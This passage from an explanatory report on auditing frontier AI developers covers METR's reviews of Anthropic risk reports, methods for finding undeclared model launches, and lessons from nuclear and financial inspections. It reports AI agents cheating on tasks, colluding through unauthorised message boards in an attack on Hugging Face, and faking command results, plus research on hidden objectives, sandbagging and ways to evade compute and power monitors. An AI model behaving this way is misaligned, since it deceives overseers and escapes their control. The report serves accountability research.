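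METR had to take some of Anthropic's claims on trust. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although part of the argument depended on the models being similar. It also relied on Anthropic's statement that nobody had reported a relevant breach of its safety policy. To check the checklist answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies.

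METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith for many of the claims, and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. The pilot is therefore decent evidence that the company had reasoned fairly well, assuming it was honest, but very little evidence that it concealed nothing.

### The 2026 reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026 METR reviewed an Anthropic report claiming that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of enabling a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions that conflict with its developer's intentions. METR saw the full report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, as well as a draft of the internal review. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions.

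METR again agreed with the conclusion, but with larger reservations. It expected the model to recognise some of Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial, and thought good behaviour in them was uninformative until someone measured the effect of that recognition. It had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with five for its predecessor, though it had checked the two models differently. Faults like these made METR suspect that Anthropic's assessment had missed others. METR recorded its view as "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. It said it would have been less confident overall if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

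METR dropped some objections for reasons that readers cannot examine. Anthropic had scanned its training environments, the tasks on which a model earns rewards, for incentives to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. This substantially reduced METR's concern, but METR was relying on the company's account of the check. The 4% hardly matters if the scan failed at random, but if it failed on the longest and most complicated environments, it may have missed the ones most likely to contain dangerous incentives.

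METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all use of Claude Code, its programming agent, instead of 10%. A random 10% sample is enough to detect common misbehavior, but it would have a 90% chance of missing a single act of sabotage.

METR's May review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), examined Anthropic's claim that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The review drew on a private supplement containing another internal review, some results from monitoring the pace of research, and the questions from a staff survey.

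That survey was Anthropic's main evidence, because its models had done so well on most of its autonomy tests that the tests no longer set an upper limit on their abilities. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. At first, 11 chose "unlikely", three thought it likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic then contacted the last five to clarify their answers, and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

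Questioning only the exceptions creates this bias. METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. METR also complained that the survey's title and framing might have nudged people towards low answers, and that employees are often poor judges of how AI affects their work. It objected to the argument built on the survey as well, because AI could speed up research dangerously while humans still set its direction.

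METR concluded that the risk was indeed very low but that Anthropic's report had not shown this. METR agreed largely because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. A summary saying only that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate but would leave out the most useful finding, which is the gap in the report's evidence. METR wrote two versions of this review. METR (2026) recommends the version that assesses the report as METR originally received it over the one that anticipates corrections Anthropic was expected to make.

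Anthropic had the right to veto both 2026 reviews but did not use it. The only redaction was in the March review, where METR reworded one minor point to reveal less.

Later reviews varied widely in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the company's internal report and called the result "relatively lightweight". METR had extensive non-public data for the November review of the section on automated research, although the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

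### From one system to the whole company

Each of these findings applies to particular models, risks and dates, so it would be a mistake to read them as findings about Anthropic as a whole. The May review, for example, covered Opus 4.6 and anything less capable, but not Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. Concluding from it that "the risk from automated research at Anthropic is very low" would have extended the finding to the model most likely to make it false.

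A conclusion about one model can be extended to a similar model, but the similarity needs its own evidence. In 2025 METR accepted that its conclusion about Opus 4 also held for Opus 4.1, after seeing confidential details of how the two models differed. In March 2026 Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 resembled Opus 4.5 closely enough to have similar aims, but METR replied that the changes in scale and training might be too large for the resemblance to offer much reassurance.

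The same model can also be riskier when another company uses it. METR wanted Anthropic's conclusion to depend on a further condition, that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. Such a developer might have weaker safeguards than Anthropic and might give the model more opportunities for sabotage.

Readers may also mistake a finding about one kind of risk for a finding about another. The 2025 report dealt only with sabotage and did not consider, for instance, whether a model could help novices produce biological weapons. A favourable finding about a model is also weak evidence of how the company conducts itself.

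Studying whole companies is not enough unless the evidence is also strong. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI that several developers use internally, and the companies had no right to approve what METR published. Even so, METR says the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability". To reach a conclusion about a company, an auditor needs to draw records from across the whole company, with enough from each team and each important type of model.

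### Two ways to write the conclusion

For the invented developer, an auditor who found no breaches could properly write:

> We examined whether the company completed its safety review before putting each model version into practical use in 2026. We drew 59 launches at random from the company's register of 400. For each, we found a review of the same version that ended before practical use began. Two approvals were undated, so we established their dates from emails sent at the time. At 95% confidence, this excludes a breach rate of 5% or more among the registered launches. We did not test whether the register was complete, but relied on the head of safety's signed statement that it was. We did not assess whether the review can detect a dangerous model.

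The same evidence would not support this version:

> Our independent audit confirms that the company reviews every model before use and that its safety process is effective.

"Every model" implies certainty about all launches, but the auditor established only a statistical limit for registered ones. "Effective" implies that the reviews achieved their purpose, when the auditor tested only whether they took place. The present tense extends a finding about 2026 into the future. The wording also omits that only one person's signature supports the claim that the register is complete.

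Overstatement is often hard to spot. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote of its survey of 16 staff that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR pointed out that one participant had never directly answered the question. It suggested that the report say so and add that the other 15, after the follow-up, put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50%. The survey offered no lower option, so a participant who thought the chance was 49% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

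## Searching for violations nobody has declared

Suppose the ten launches are missing from the invented developer's register for three reasons. A partnerships team forgot to register six builds it made for customers. A research group began using three models on its own computers, believing the rule did not apply there. One manager skipped a review to meet a deadline and then deleted the model from the access logs. An auditor with a discovery mandate has to look for these launches without knowing how many there are, or whether there are any.

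### Where to look

The auditor starts by asking who would gain from breaking the promise. If a review takes two weeks, those who gain the most from skipping it are teams with a launch date to meet and researchers who want a powerful new model to help with their own work. The auditor should then work out what trace each suspected violation would leave. If a team skips reviews to save time, its models will go into use very soon after training ends. Before opening any files, the auditor should write down the suspicion, the expected trace and the evidence that would count against the suspicion, because anyone who searches a large company's records for long enough will find something odd.

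Next, the auditor checks whether the register is complete by picking model identifiers from the access logs and looking for them in the register. This reveals the six customer builds, because customers could not use them without leaving identifiers in the logs. The auditor can also check the register against cloud invoices, customer contracts and bug reports. The comparison only works if the records are independent. If the program that grants access also fills in the register, a model missing from the register will also be missing from the logs.

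A mismatch may come from a typing error or a renamed model. The auditor looks for an explanation of each one in documents and logs, and keeps a list of those that nobody can explain.

Auditors should interview the people who allocate computers, pay the bills or answer customers' complaints, as well as the safety team. "Which models have you used this year?" is a better question than "Did your team follow the rule?", because people can answer it without realizing that their answer may point to a violation. In the example, an engineer names a model that isn't in the register, and the auditor finds it on the research group's computers along with two others.

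Confidential reports from employees can uncover things that nobody wrote down. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective and to be able to test many kinds of claim. They were writing about treaties between governments, but think many of their methods would also work for domestic regulation. Reports should go straight to the auditor, and employees who make them need protection from retaliation. The auditor still has to confirm each report, since the employee may have seen only part of the story or may hold a grudge. Confirming it from documents also lets the auditor publish the finding without exposing the employee.

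An inspection without notice gives staff no time to hide evidence. The auditor picks the day and the office, and copies the logs before telling anyone what the search is about. The developer has to agree to such visits in advance, probably in the contract. But the auditor cannot recover a record that someone deleted months ago unless a backup survives. In the example no backup survives, so the whole search misses the manager's launch.

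### Balancing the computing budget

A large training run is harder to hide than a log entry because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did and outsiders check it. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) are unaccounted for to allow a violation. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium in a similar way.

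The table applies the method to the invented developer, and all its figures are also invented. The standard error measures how far off each figure typically is.

| | Million chip-hours | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (100,000 chips for 8,760 hours) | 876 | 4 |
| Declared training | 300 | 3 |
| Declared research | 190 | 8 |
| Declared customer use | 280 | 10 |
| Idle time and repairs | 70 | 6 |
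| **Remainder** (capacity less the other four) | **36** | **15** |

If the errors are independent, their squares add up, so the standard error of the remainder is:

√(4² + 3² + 8² + 10² + 6²) = 15

If there were no hidden use, the remainder would be zero apart from measurement error. Random error would push it above 1.645 × 15, or about 25 million chip-hours, only 5% of the time, so the auditor can use 25 million as the threshold for asking questions. The remainder of 36 million exceeds it, so the auditor asks for an explanation and learns that the developer lent chips to a partner in the spring. The contract and invoices account for 22 million chip-hours, which leaves 14 million.

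That is below the alarm line, but it does not rule out a hidden run. A run that used exactly 25 million chip-hours would raise the alarm only half the time, because errors are as likely to lower the remainder as to raise it. For a 95% chance of detection, the run has to exceed the alarm line by another 1.645 standard errors:

smallest reliably detectable run = (1.645 + 1.645) × 15 ≈ 49 million chip-hours

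This is nearly 6% of the developer's capacity, or about 23,000 chips running for three months. Smaller runs could easily go unnoticed, even if the auditor did the calculation honestly.

More detailed records make hidden runs easier to detect. Suppose the developer has ten equal data centres and the auditor balances each one every quarter, making 40 separate sums. If the errors are independent and equally large, each sum has a standard error of 2.4 million chip-hours. With 40 chances of a false alarm, the auditor needs a stricter threshold of about three standard errors, but can still reliably detect a hidden run of about 11 million chip-hours within one data centre and one quarter. The improvement disappears if the developer spreads the run thinly across all the sites, or if the errors share a cause, such as a meter model that always reads 2% low.

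The developer could also disguise the secret training run by declaring its 40 million chip-hours as customer use, and the accounts would still balance. The auditor therefore needs outside evidence for each category. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that when a developer rents its computers, the cloud provider can probably already measure how much computing each workload consumes. That gives the auditor a total from someone other than the developer. But a provider mostly can't verify what a workload does in any detail without seeing the customer's confidential code or data.

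Electricity use may show what kind of work the chips are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a method for detecting training that has been declared as inference (running finished models). It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Against most of the disguises in the study, the method detected training in at least three-quarters of five-minute windows, and real runs last for days or months, which would give it many chances. The disguises that worked better slowed the computing or made the training less efficient. These results are encouraging, but the researchers tried four of the disguises on only a single chip and did not run the other four on hardware. The method also misclassifies some other kinds of work as training. Scher and Thiergart had expected it to be difficult to classify work by power use if a well-resourced government was trying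 to cheat.

Compute accounting is useful only for finding violations that need a lot of computing. Launching a finished model without a review needs very little, so none of the ten missing launches would show up in the balance.

### A search across four developers

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the broadest search so far of what goes on inside frontier developers. METR asked whether AI agents working inside the companies could deliberately cause harm there, rather than checking a list of declared practices. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, the findings covered means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (why they might try) and opportunity. An auditor looking for violations by people could use the same headings.

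Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them. The *Progress Report* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. This conclusion is about what could happen and does not show that any company had broken a commitment.

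Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, describes the exercise as a pilot. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public evidence METR could use publicly. The companies could not veto the public report, but readers cannot tell whether the evidence the companies held back was more worrying than the evidence they let METR use.

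METR has since published advice on repeating such assessments, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which suggests studying a developer's internal incidents and asking whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse ones. If a company's incident log gets shorter, the company may have fixed the problem, or it may have trained its models to leave fewer traces. METR lists a second exercise for August to October 2026.

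### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR got the chance to investigate a known incident. It published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which it thought could take weeks or months.

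METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an inquiry in which Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they studied, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed to investigate seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid what they were doing. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

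The investigators spent much of their effort checking whether they had the whole record. On the first visit OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and added about 200 more when they asked. It also supplied everything the agents had posted on an improvised message board, although the full set arrived late on the last day. In its first draft, METR wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions.

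On the second visit the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find who had written them. Fifteen were about the attack, and METR could find the author of only three in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search rule that METR could assess. This time METR traced 99 out of 100 random messages to an agent in its collection, though for six it could not find the exact action that had produced the message. It estimated that it now had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

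This is the same as comparing access logs with a register. The comparison changed the investigation because METR made it before finalising its report and OpenAI responded with more data. If METR had published after the first visit, its account would have been based on less than a third of the record.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated test would score them, rather than to steal its answers.

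In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent had also tampered with the evidence by faking the result of a command. All the examples METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An earlier search for deception had missed the practice altogether, and the later search, which looked specifically for tampering, still missed a known case.

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens, so METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents and checked what it could by hand. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, overlooked a large amount of data in one early chart, and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one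 case it failed to make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that the AI agents doing its analysis were lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. A different developer's model would have been safer, at least as a second reader.

METR also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. It could request data but not search OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not question the internal model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. METR stated that it had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

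The investigators already knew that the attack had taken place, so their success is weak evidence that an auditor would have noticed it unprompted. The agreement also excluded the questions most likely to reveal further violations, such as whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI had said publicly that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they went on compromising its own systems after 13 July, but both matters were out of scope.

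### Hidden behaviour inside a model

A developer may also be unaware of a violation because its model behaves well whenever it is being observed. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a secret flaw and another team tries to find it. Because the first team knows what the flaw is, researchers can measure how well the second team searched.

The best-known example is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the systems that grade AI responses, including by exploiting their known mistakes, and then trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what to look for. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden aim, while the fourth, which could only converse with it, did not. The successful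 teams used the model's internal activity, prompts designed to make it slip up, and the training data, which discussed the graders' mistakes. This suggests that access to the weights and training data matters a great deal, but only one team lacked it, so the difference could also have been due to skill or luck.

People cannot play the same game twice once they know the answer, so Anthropic replaced them with AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved this game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data and reading the model's internal activity were both crucial. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, so the rates may be inflated. Another agent held hundreds of probing conversations with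 each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to go through many suspicious transcripts to identify them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on a much larger set of 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An AI investigator could name ten suspected behaviours per model, and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best of the 12 tools, which used a second model to write many varied texts for the model being investigated to continue.

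Average success rates across all tools varied widely between models, from 51.3% for those that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, with milder training against confessing, to 22.2% for those that had learned from example conversations, with stronger training against confessing. For the second group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that examine a model's internal activity did worse than the best conversational ones, which seems to contradict the result of the earlier game. One likely reason is that the model in that game had also learned from documents, so the success of three teams out of four may reflect a fairly easy target.

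AuditBench also shows the value of searching in more than one way. When the investigator could read transcripts from Petri, an automated tool for probing models, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. But it recognised models that agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 with ordinary conversation alone. For models that withhold information to protect animals, the number of successful attempts fell from 60 to 37.

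Every model in these games has a flaw, so investigators can't wrongly accuse an innocent one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. A team led by the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed their true capabilities in tests. In 160 hours of work, the investigators caught one of the two, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two of the five correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin would do on average.

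One method partly worked. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. The team that prepared the models had built the sandbagging in directly and had given the harmless models odd habits to confuse the investigators. The test therefore resembles deliberate concealment by a malicious developer more than a flaw that arises by accident in training. Taylor and colleagues say they tested too few models to estimate a detection rate.

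### How much a clean search is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is hiding a serious violation, and an auditor then searches and finds nothing. How far the reader should change their mind depends on the search's detection rate, *d*, which is the chance that it would have found a violation if there was one. If *p* is the reader's initial estimate and the search raises no false alarms, the new estimate is:

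*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

With a detection rate of 90%, the estimate falls from 20% to about 2%. With a rate of 35%, close to AuditBench's result for ordinary conversation, it falls only to 14%. If the detection rate is unknown, readers can't tell how much the clean result should lower the estimate, and a long report with hundreds of interviews may persuade them more than it should.

An auditor can measure the rate by having someone plant test violations. For the invented developer, a person outside the departments under audit could create 20 harmless models, put them to use without a review and leave them out of the register. Ten would imitate carelessness and the rest concealment, with altered logs or misleading names. The auditors should know that tests exist, but not how many or what kind. A third party should hold a sealed list of the tests from the start, so that a manager whose real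 violation is found can't claim it was a test.

Suppose the auditors find 16 of the 20, a detection rate of 80%. With so few tests, they can claim at 95% confidence only that the true rate is at least 60%. Even if they had found all 20, they could claim only that it is at least 86%. The rate may also differ by type of violation. If they found all ten careless omissions but only six of the ten concealed launches, the true rate for concealed launches might be as low as 30%.

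Planted violations also test the search only against tricks that the planter thought of, and a developer that plants its own has a reason to make them easy to find. This matters because tools that did well on easy models in AuditBench were nearly useless on hard ones. The planter should therefore be an outsider with an incentive to fool the auditors. The auditors should also count false alarms by planting oddities that break no rule, as the sandbagging game did.

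Some automated detectors need repeated testing because they can stop working without visible signs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies a monitor designed to detect hidden training from the current that chips draw. Its operators calibrate it on examples of permitted work. When 18 short stretches of training got into a calibration set of 340, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden run. It also raised fewer false alarms, so it would have seemed to its operators to be working better. Testing it with a planted training run would have exposed the fault.

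Auditors can also test a monitor by attacking it. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and that METR and Redwood employees spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability is a way past the monitor, but calculating a detection rate would also require counting the attempts that the monitor caught.

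If planting is impossible, two teams can search separately and compare results. Suppose one finds six unregistered launches, the other finds five, and three appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's six, which suggests that it finds about half of all unregistered launches. Its five would then be about half of the total, making the total around ten. Together the teams have found eight, so about two remain undiscovered. This estimate will be too low if both teams looked in the same easy places, and both may have had no chance of finding a launch whose log someone deleted.

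### Wording a discovery report

After finding nine of the ten missing launches, the auditor of the invented developer could write:

> We looked for models that employees or customers used in 2026 without a completed safety review, whether or not the company had registered them. We compared the register with access logs, cloud invoices and customer contracts, interviewed 31 employees we chose ourselves, and took confidential reports for ten weeks. We found nine unregistered launches, all of which appear to be mistakes. An outside specialist had planted 20 test violations without telling us how many there were. We found all ten that imitated carelessness and six of the ten that imitated concealment, so we could have missed a concealed launch. Our comparison of computing capacity with declared use could reliably detect only hidden training runs larger than about 49 million chip-hours. We did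 not search computers that the company's partners operate. We describe two discrepancies that remain unexplained in an annex.

Auditors could truthfully write "We found no evidence of deliberate violations" after looking for only one afternoon, so readers also need to know where the auditors searched and how many of the concealed tests they missed.

The report should describe the nine launches as a minimum, because the auditors found them by looking where they expected trouble. For the same reason, dividing nine by the number of registered launches would not give the company's breach rate. The company should have a chance to correct factual mistakes before publication, and the report should identify any correction that changed a finding. Publishing the exact search methods could help someone evade the next audit, so the auditors can give those details to a regulator or the company's board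 instead. The public version would still include the detection rates and the list of places the auditors did not search.

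## What nuclear, financial and emissions inspections learned about hidden violations

AI audits are too new for anyone to know how often a check of declared practices misses a hidden violation. Older inspection regimes have missed such violations, and investigators later worked out why. Iraq built a secret nuclear programme while inspectors measured its declared uranium. Auditors approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, while it reported cash that did not exist. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official test but exceeded emission limits on the road.

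### Iraq's declared and undeclared uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Its agreement with Iraq gave the agency the right and the duty to check all the country's nuclear material. Routine inspections were much narrower, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010). Inspectors normally visited only the facilities Iraq had declared, and inside them only "strategic points", the agreed places for measuring the material.

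At the Tuwaitha research centre, Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. In other buildings on the same site, its scientists separated plutonium and experimented with enriching uranium, which means increasing the share of the isotope used in bombs. Iraq also built larger plants elsewhere. Parts of this secret programme broke no reporting rule at the time. Iraq fed one plant with more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate it had produced itself, and it did not have to report this material because it was not yet pure enough to count. Several other big plants were still under construction, and Iraq had no firm duty to report them until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

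The press had speculated about secret work for years, but according to the IAEA no hard information was available. At least one government already suspected the plant at Tarmiya. The agency could have asked for a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but its officials regarded this as confrontational and thought they would need compelling evidence first. Robert Kelley, who took part in the Iraq inspections, argues that the agency has in practice given up this power by hardly ever using it. One lesson he draws in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) is that inspectors find it hard to recover rights they have given away.

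The programme was discovered only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers. A participant interviewed by PNNL, an American government laboratory, called these "dream conditions for verification". Governments gave the teams intelligence about where to look, which led one team to a store of documents about the weapons programme. Even so, Iraq denied any work on weapons until the seventh inspection, in October 1991, according to FAS.

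The ordinary inspections had given good protection against the misuse of declared uranium. Iraq later described a crash plan to take highly enriched uranium out of its declared reactor fuel, with April 1991 as the deadline for the first stage. The IAEA judged that this would have been a "readily detectable violation". Rosenthal and colleagues likewise report no significant diversion of declared material under agreements of this type. But the inspections also gave a government that wanted a bomb a reason to get its uranium somewhere else.

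### From correctness to completeness

After 1991, the IAEA's member states wanted it to check that countries' declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency soon had to do this in two countries with very different attitudes to inspection.

North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1992 that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in a single operation. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the equipment, and laboratory analysis of the particles they collected indicated several operations. American satellite images also showed two structures that looked like disguised waste stores. The agency demanded a special inspection, North Korea refused, and the agency's board reported it to the Security Council. The agency had detected a false declaration, but neither it nor the Security Council could make North Korea open the two sites.

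South Africa let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary, although its first declaration omitted that it had once built nuclear weapons. Inspectors investigated a test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance. They also asked about discrepancies in the uranium inventory. This pressure contributed to the government's decision to disclose the weapons programme in 1993. Inspectors had found the discrepancies by checking the declaration, so in this case they learned where to search from verification.

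In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that countries can sign. Rosenthal and colleagues describe what it changed.

| | Routine practice before 1991 | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the country reports | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Also mines, waste, related research, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment |
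| Access at declared sites | Agreed strategic points | Every building |
| Access elsewhere | Special inspections, almost never used | On request, when inspectors have a question or find an inconsistency |
| Environmental sampling | Not in use | At declared facilities and at other locations |

Wider reporting helps because a secret programme needs many things besides uranium. For example, a country that enriches uranium in centrifuges must first make or import rotors, and if it imports them, the exporter's records can contradict its declaration. Sampling helps because traces of material often remain after people have moved the equipment, and a laboratory can identify particles left behind even after a technician has cleaned the room.

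Even with these powers, the agency words its findings with care. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* describes the "broader conclusion" that the agency can draw about countries that carry out both agreements faithfully. The conclusion is that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, because inspectors found no indication of diversion or of undeclared material. The agency had reached this conclusion for 72 countries at the end of 2020. However, the protocol is voluntary, and a government can stop cooperating. Iran began applying it provisionally in 2016 and stopped in February 2021.

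The most useful lesson for AI audits is that Iraq's agreement had covered undeclared material all along, but the inspectors lacked the access and information to act on that provision. An AI auditor whose contract covers "all models" but who is allowed to see only the safety team's files is in much the same position.

The comparison is weaker for measurement. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and physics limits how much plutonium a reactor can produce. AI auditors can similarly count chip-hours, but a skipped safety review leaves no physical residue, and no instrument measures whether a model would resist its developer's control. If an AI developer opened every building to auditors, they might be able to determine whether it had trained an undeclared model but still disagree about whether its declared models were safe.

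### Watchdogs and bloodhounds

Accountants have argued for more than a century about whether auditors should search for fraud. In the Kingston Cotton Mill case of 1896, the manager of an English mill had overstated its stocks of cotton and yarn for several years. The auditors accepted his signed certificates, and the company paid dividends out of profits it had not made. Critics pointed out that the auditors could have exposed the impossible figures by adding each year's purchases to the opening stock and subtracting the sales.

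The Court of Appeal held that the auditors were not liable. Lord Justice Lopes wrote that an auditor "is a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". He thought an auditor could believe a trusted employee but had to investigate thoroughly if something aroused suspicion. This rule is weak against competent fraudsters, who take care not to arouse suspicion. The manager's certificate came from the person with the most to hide. Auditors now call such a certificate a representation.

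Auditing practice changed only after another scandal. In 1938 investigators found that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had listed millions of dollars of inventory that did not exist. Its auditors had not inspected the warehouses because professional standards did not require it. From 1939, American standards called for auditors to observe inventory counts and ask customers directly what they owed.

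Most countries now use or adapt International Standard on Auditing 240 (ISA 240), which requires auditors to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts as a whole contain no material misstatement, whether through fraud or error. Reasonable assurance means high confidence but not certainty. The company's managers and board remain mainly responsible for preventing and detecting fraud.

ISA 240 also requires auditors to do some searching when nothing looks wrong. In every audit, they must treat the risk that managers will override the company's controls as significant. They therefore test accounting entries, look for bias in estimates and ask whether unusual transactions have a business purpose. Rules for AI audits could likewise require every auditor to compare access logs with the model register, however honest the developer seems.

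The standard's international board published the latest revision in 2025, and it applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It sets out the auditor's own duties before those of management and gives more guidance on what to do when fraud is suspected. Auditors of listed companies will also have to describe in their public report the fraud risks that needed most of their attention. The basic aim is still to find fraud that would distort the accounts, and auditors may miss a theft too small to do so.

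### Wirecard's annual audits and its special investigation

The accounting firm EY audited Wirecard every year and approved its accounts up to 2018. Much of the company's reported profit came from partner firms in Asia that supposedly handled payments on its behalf. Wirecard said the proceeds were in accounts run by a trustee. According to the *Financial Times*, EY went for years without asking a bank in Singapore directly whether it held the money, and relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard instead. Confirming a balance with the bank is one of the most basic checks in auditing, so EY's failure was partly a failure of ordinary verification.

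The *Financial Times* had published evidence of false accounting, some of it from a whistleblower in Wirecard's Singapore office. In October 2019 the company's supervisory board hired another firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG was examining specific allegations, so it did not have to decide whether the accounts as a whole were fair. It asked for original evidence that the partners' customers, revenue and bank balances existed, but did not get enough.

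In April 2020, KPMG reported that it could not establish whether Wirecard's partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 was genuine, or obtain sufficient evidence for about €1 billion in the trustee's accounts. It did not say that Wirecard had committed fraud. Days before the report was published, Wirecard had told investors that the investigation had found no evidence of balance-sheet manipulation. In June, two banks in the Philippines said that the documents recording Wirecard's deposits were false. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, €1.9 billion turned out to be missing, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

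KPMG had advantages that EY had lacked in earlier years, above all a list of allegations to guide its search, so the contrast does not prove that a special investigation would find fraud without one. It does show the value of treating missing evidence as a finding. An auditor who asks an AI developer for a research cluster's logs and never receives them should report that rather than accept a manager's summary instead.

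In 2021, Germany changed its law to tighten the rules on how long a firm may audit the same listed company, increase auditors' liability and give the financial regulator stronger powers to investigate company accounts itself.

### How frauds come to light

The Wirecard case fits a wider pattern. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, reported by members who investigated them. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the frauds, and external audits to only 2%, even though 83% of the victims had outside auditors for their financial statements. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and about a third came from outsiders such as customers and suppliers.

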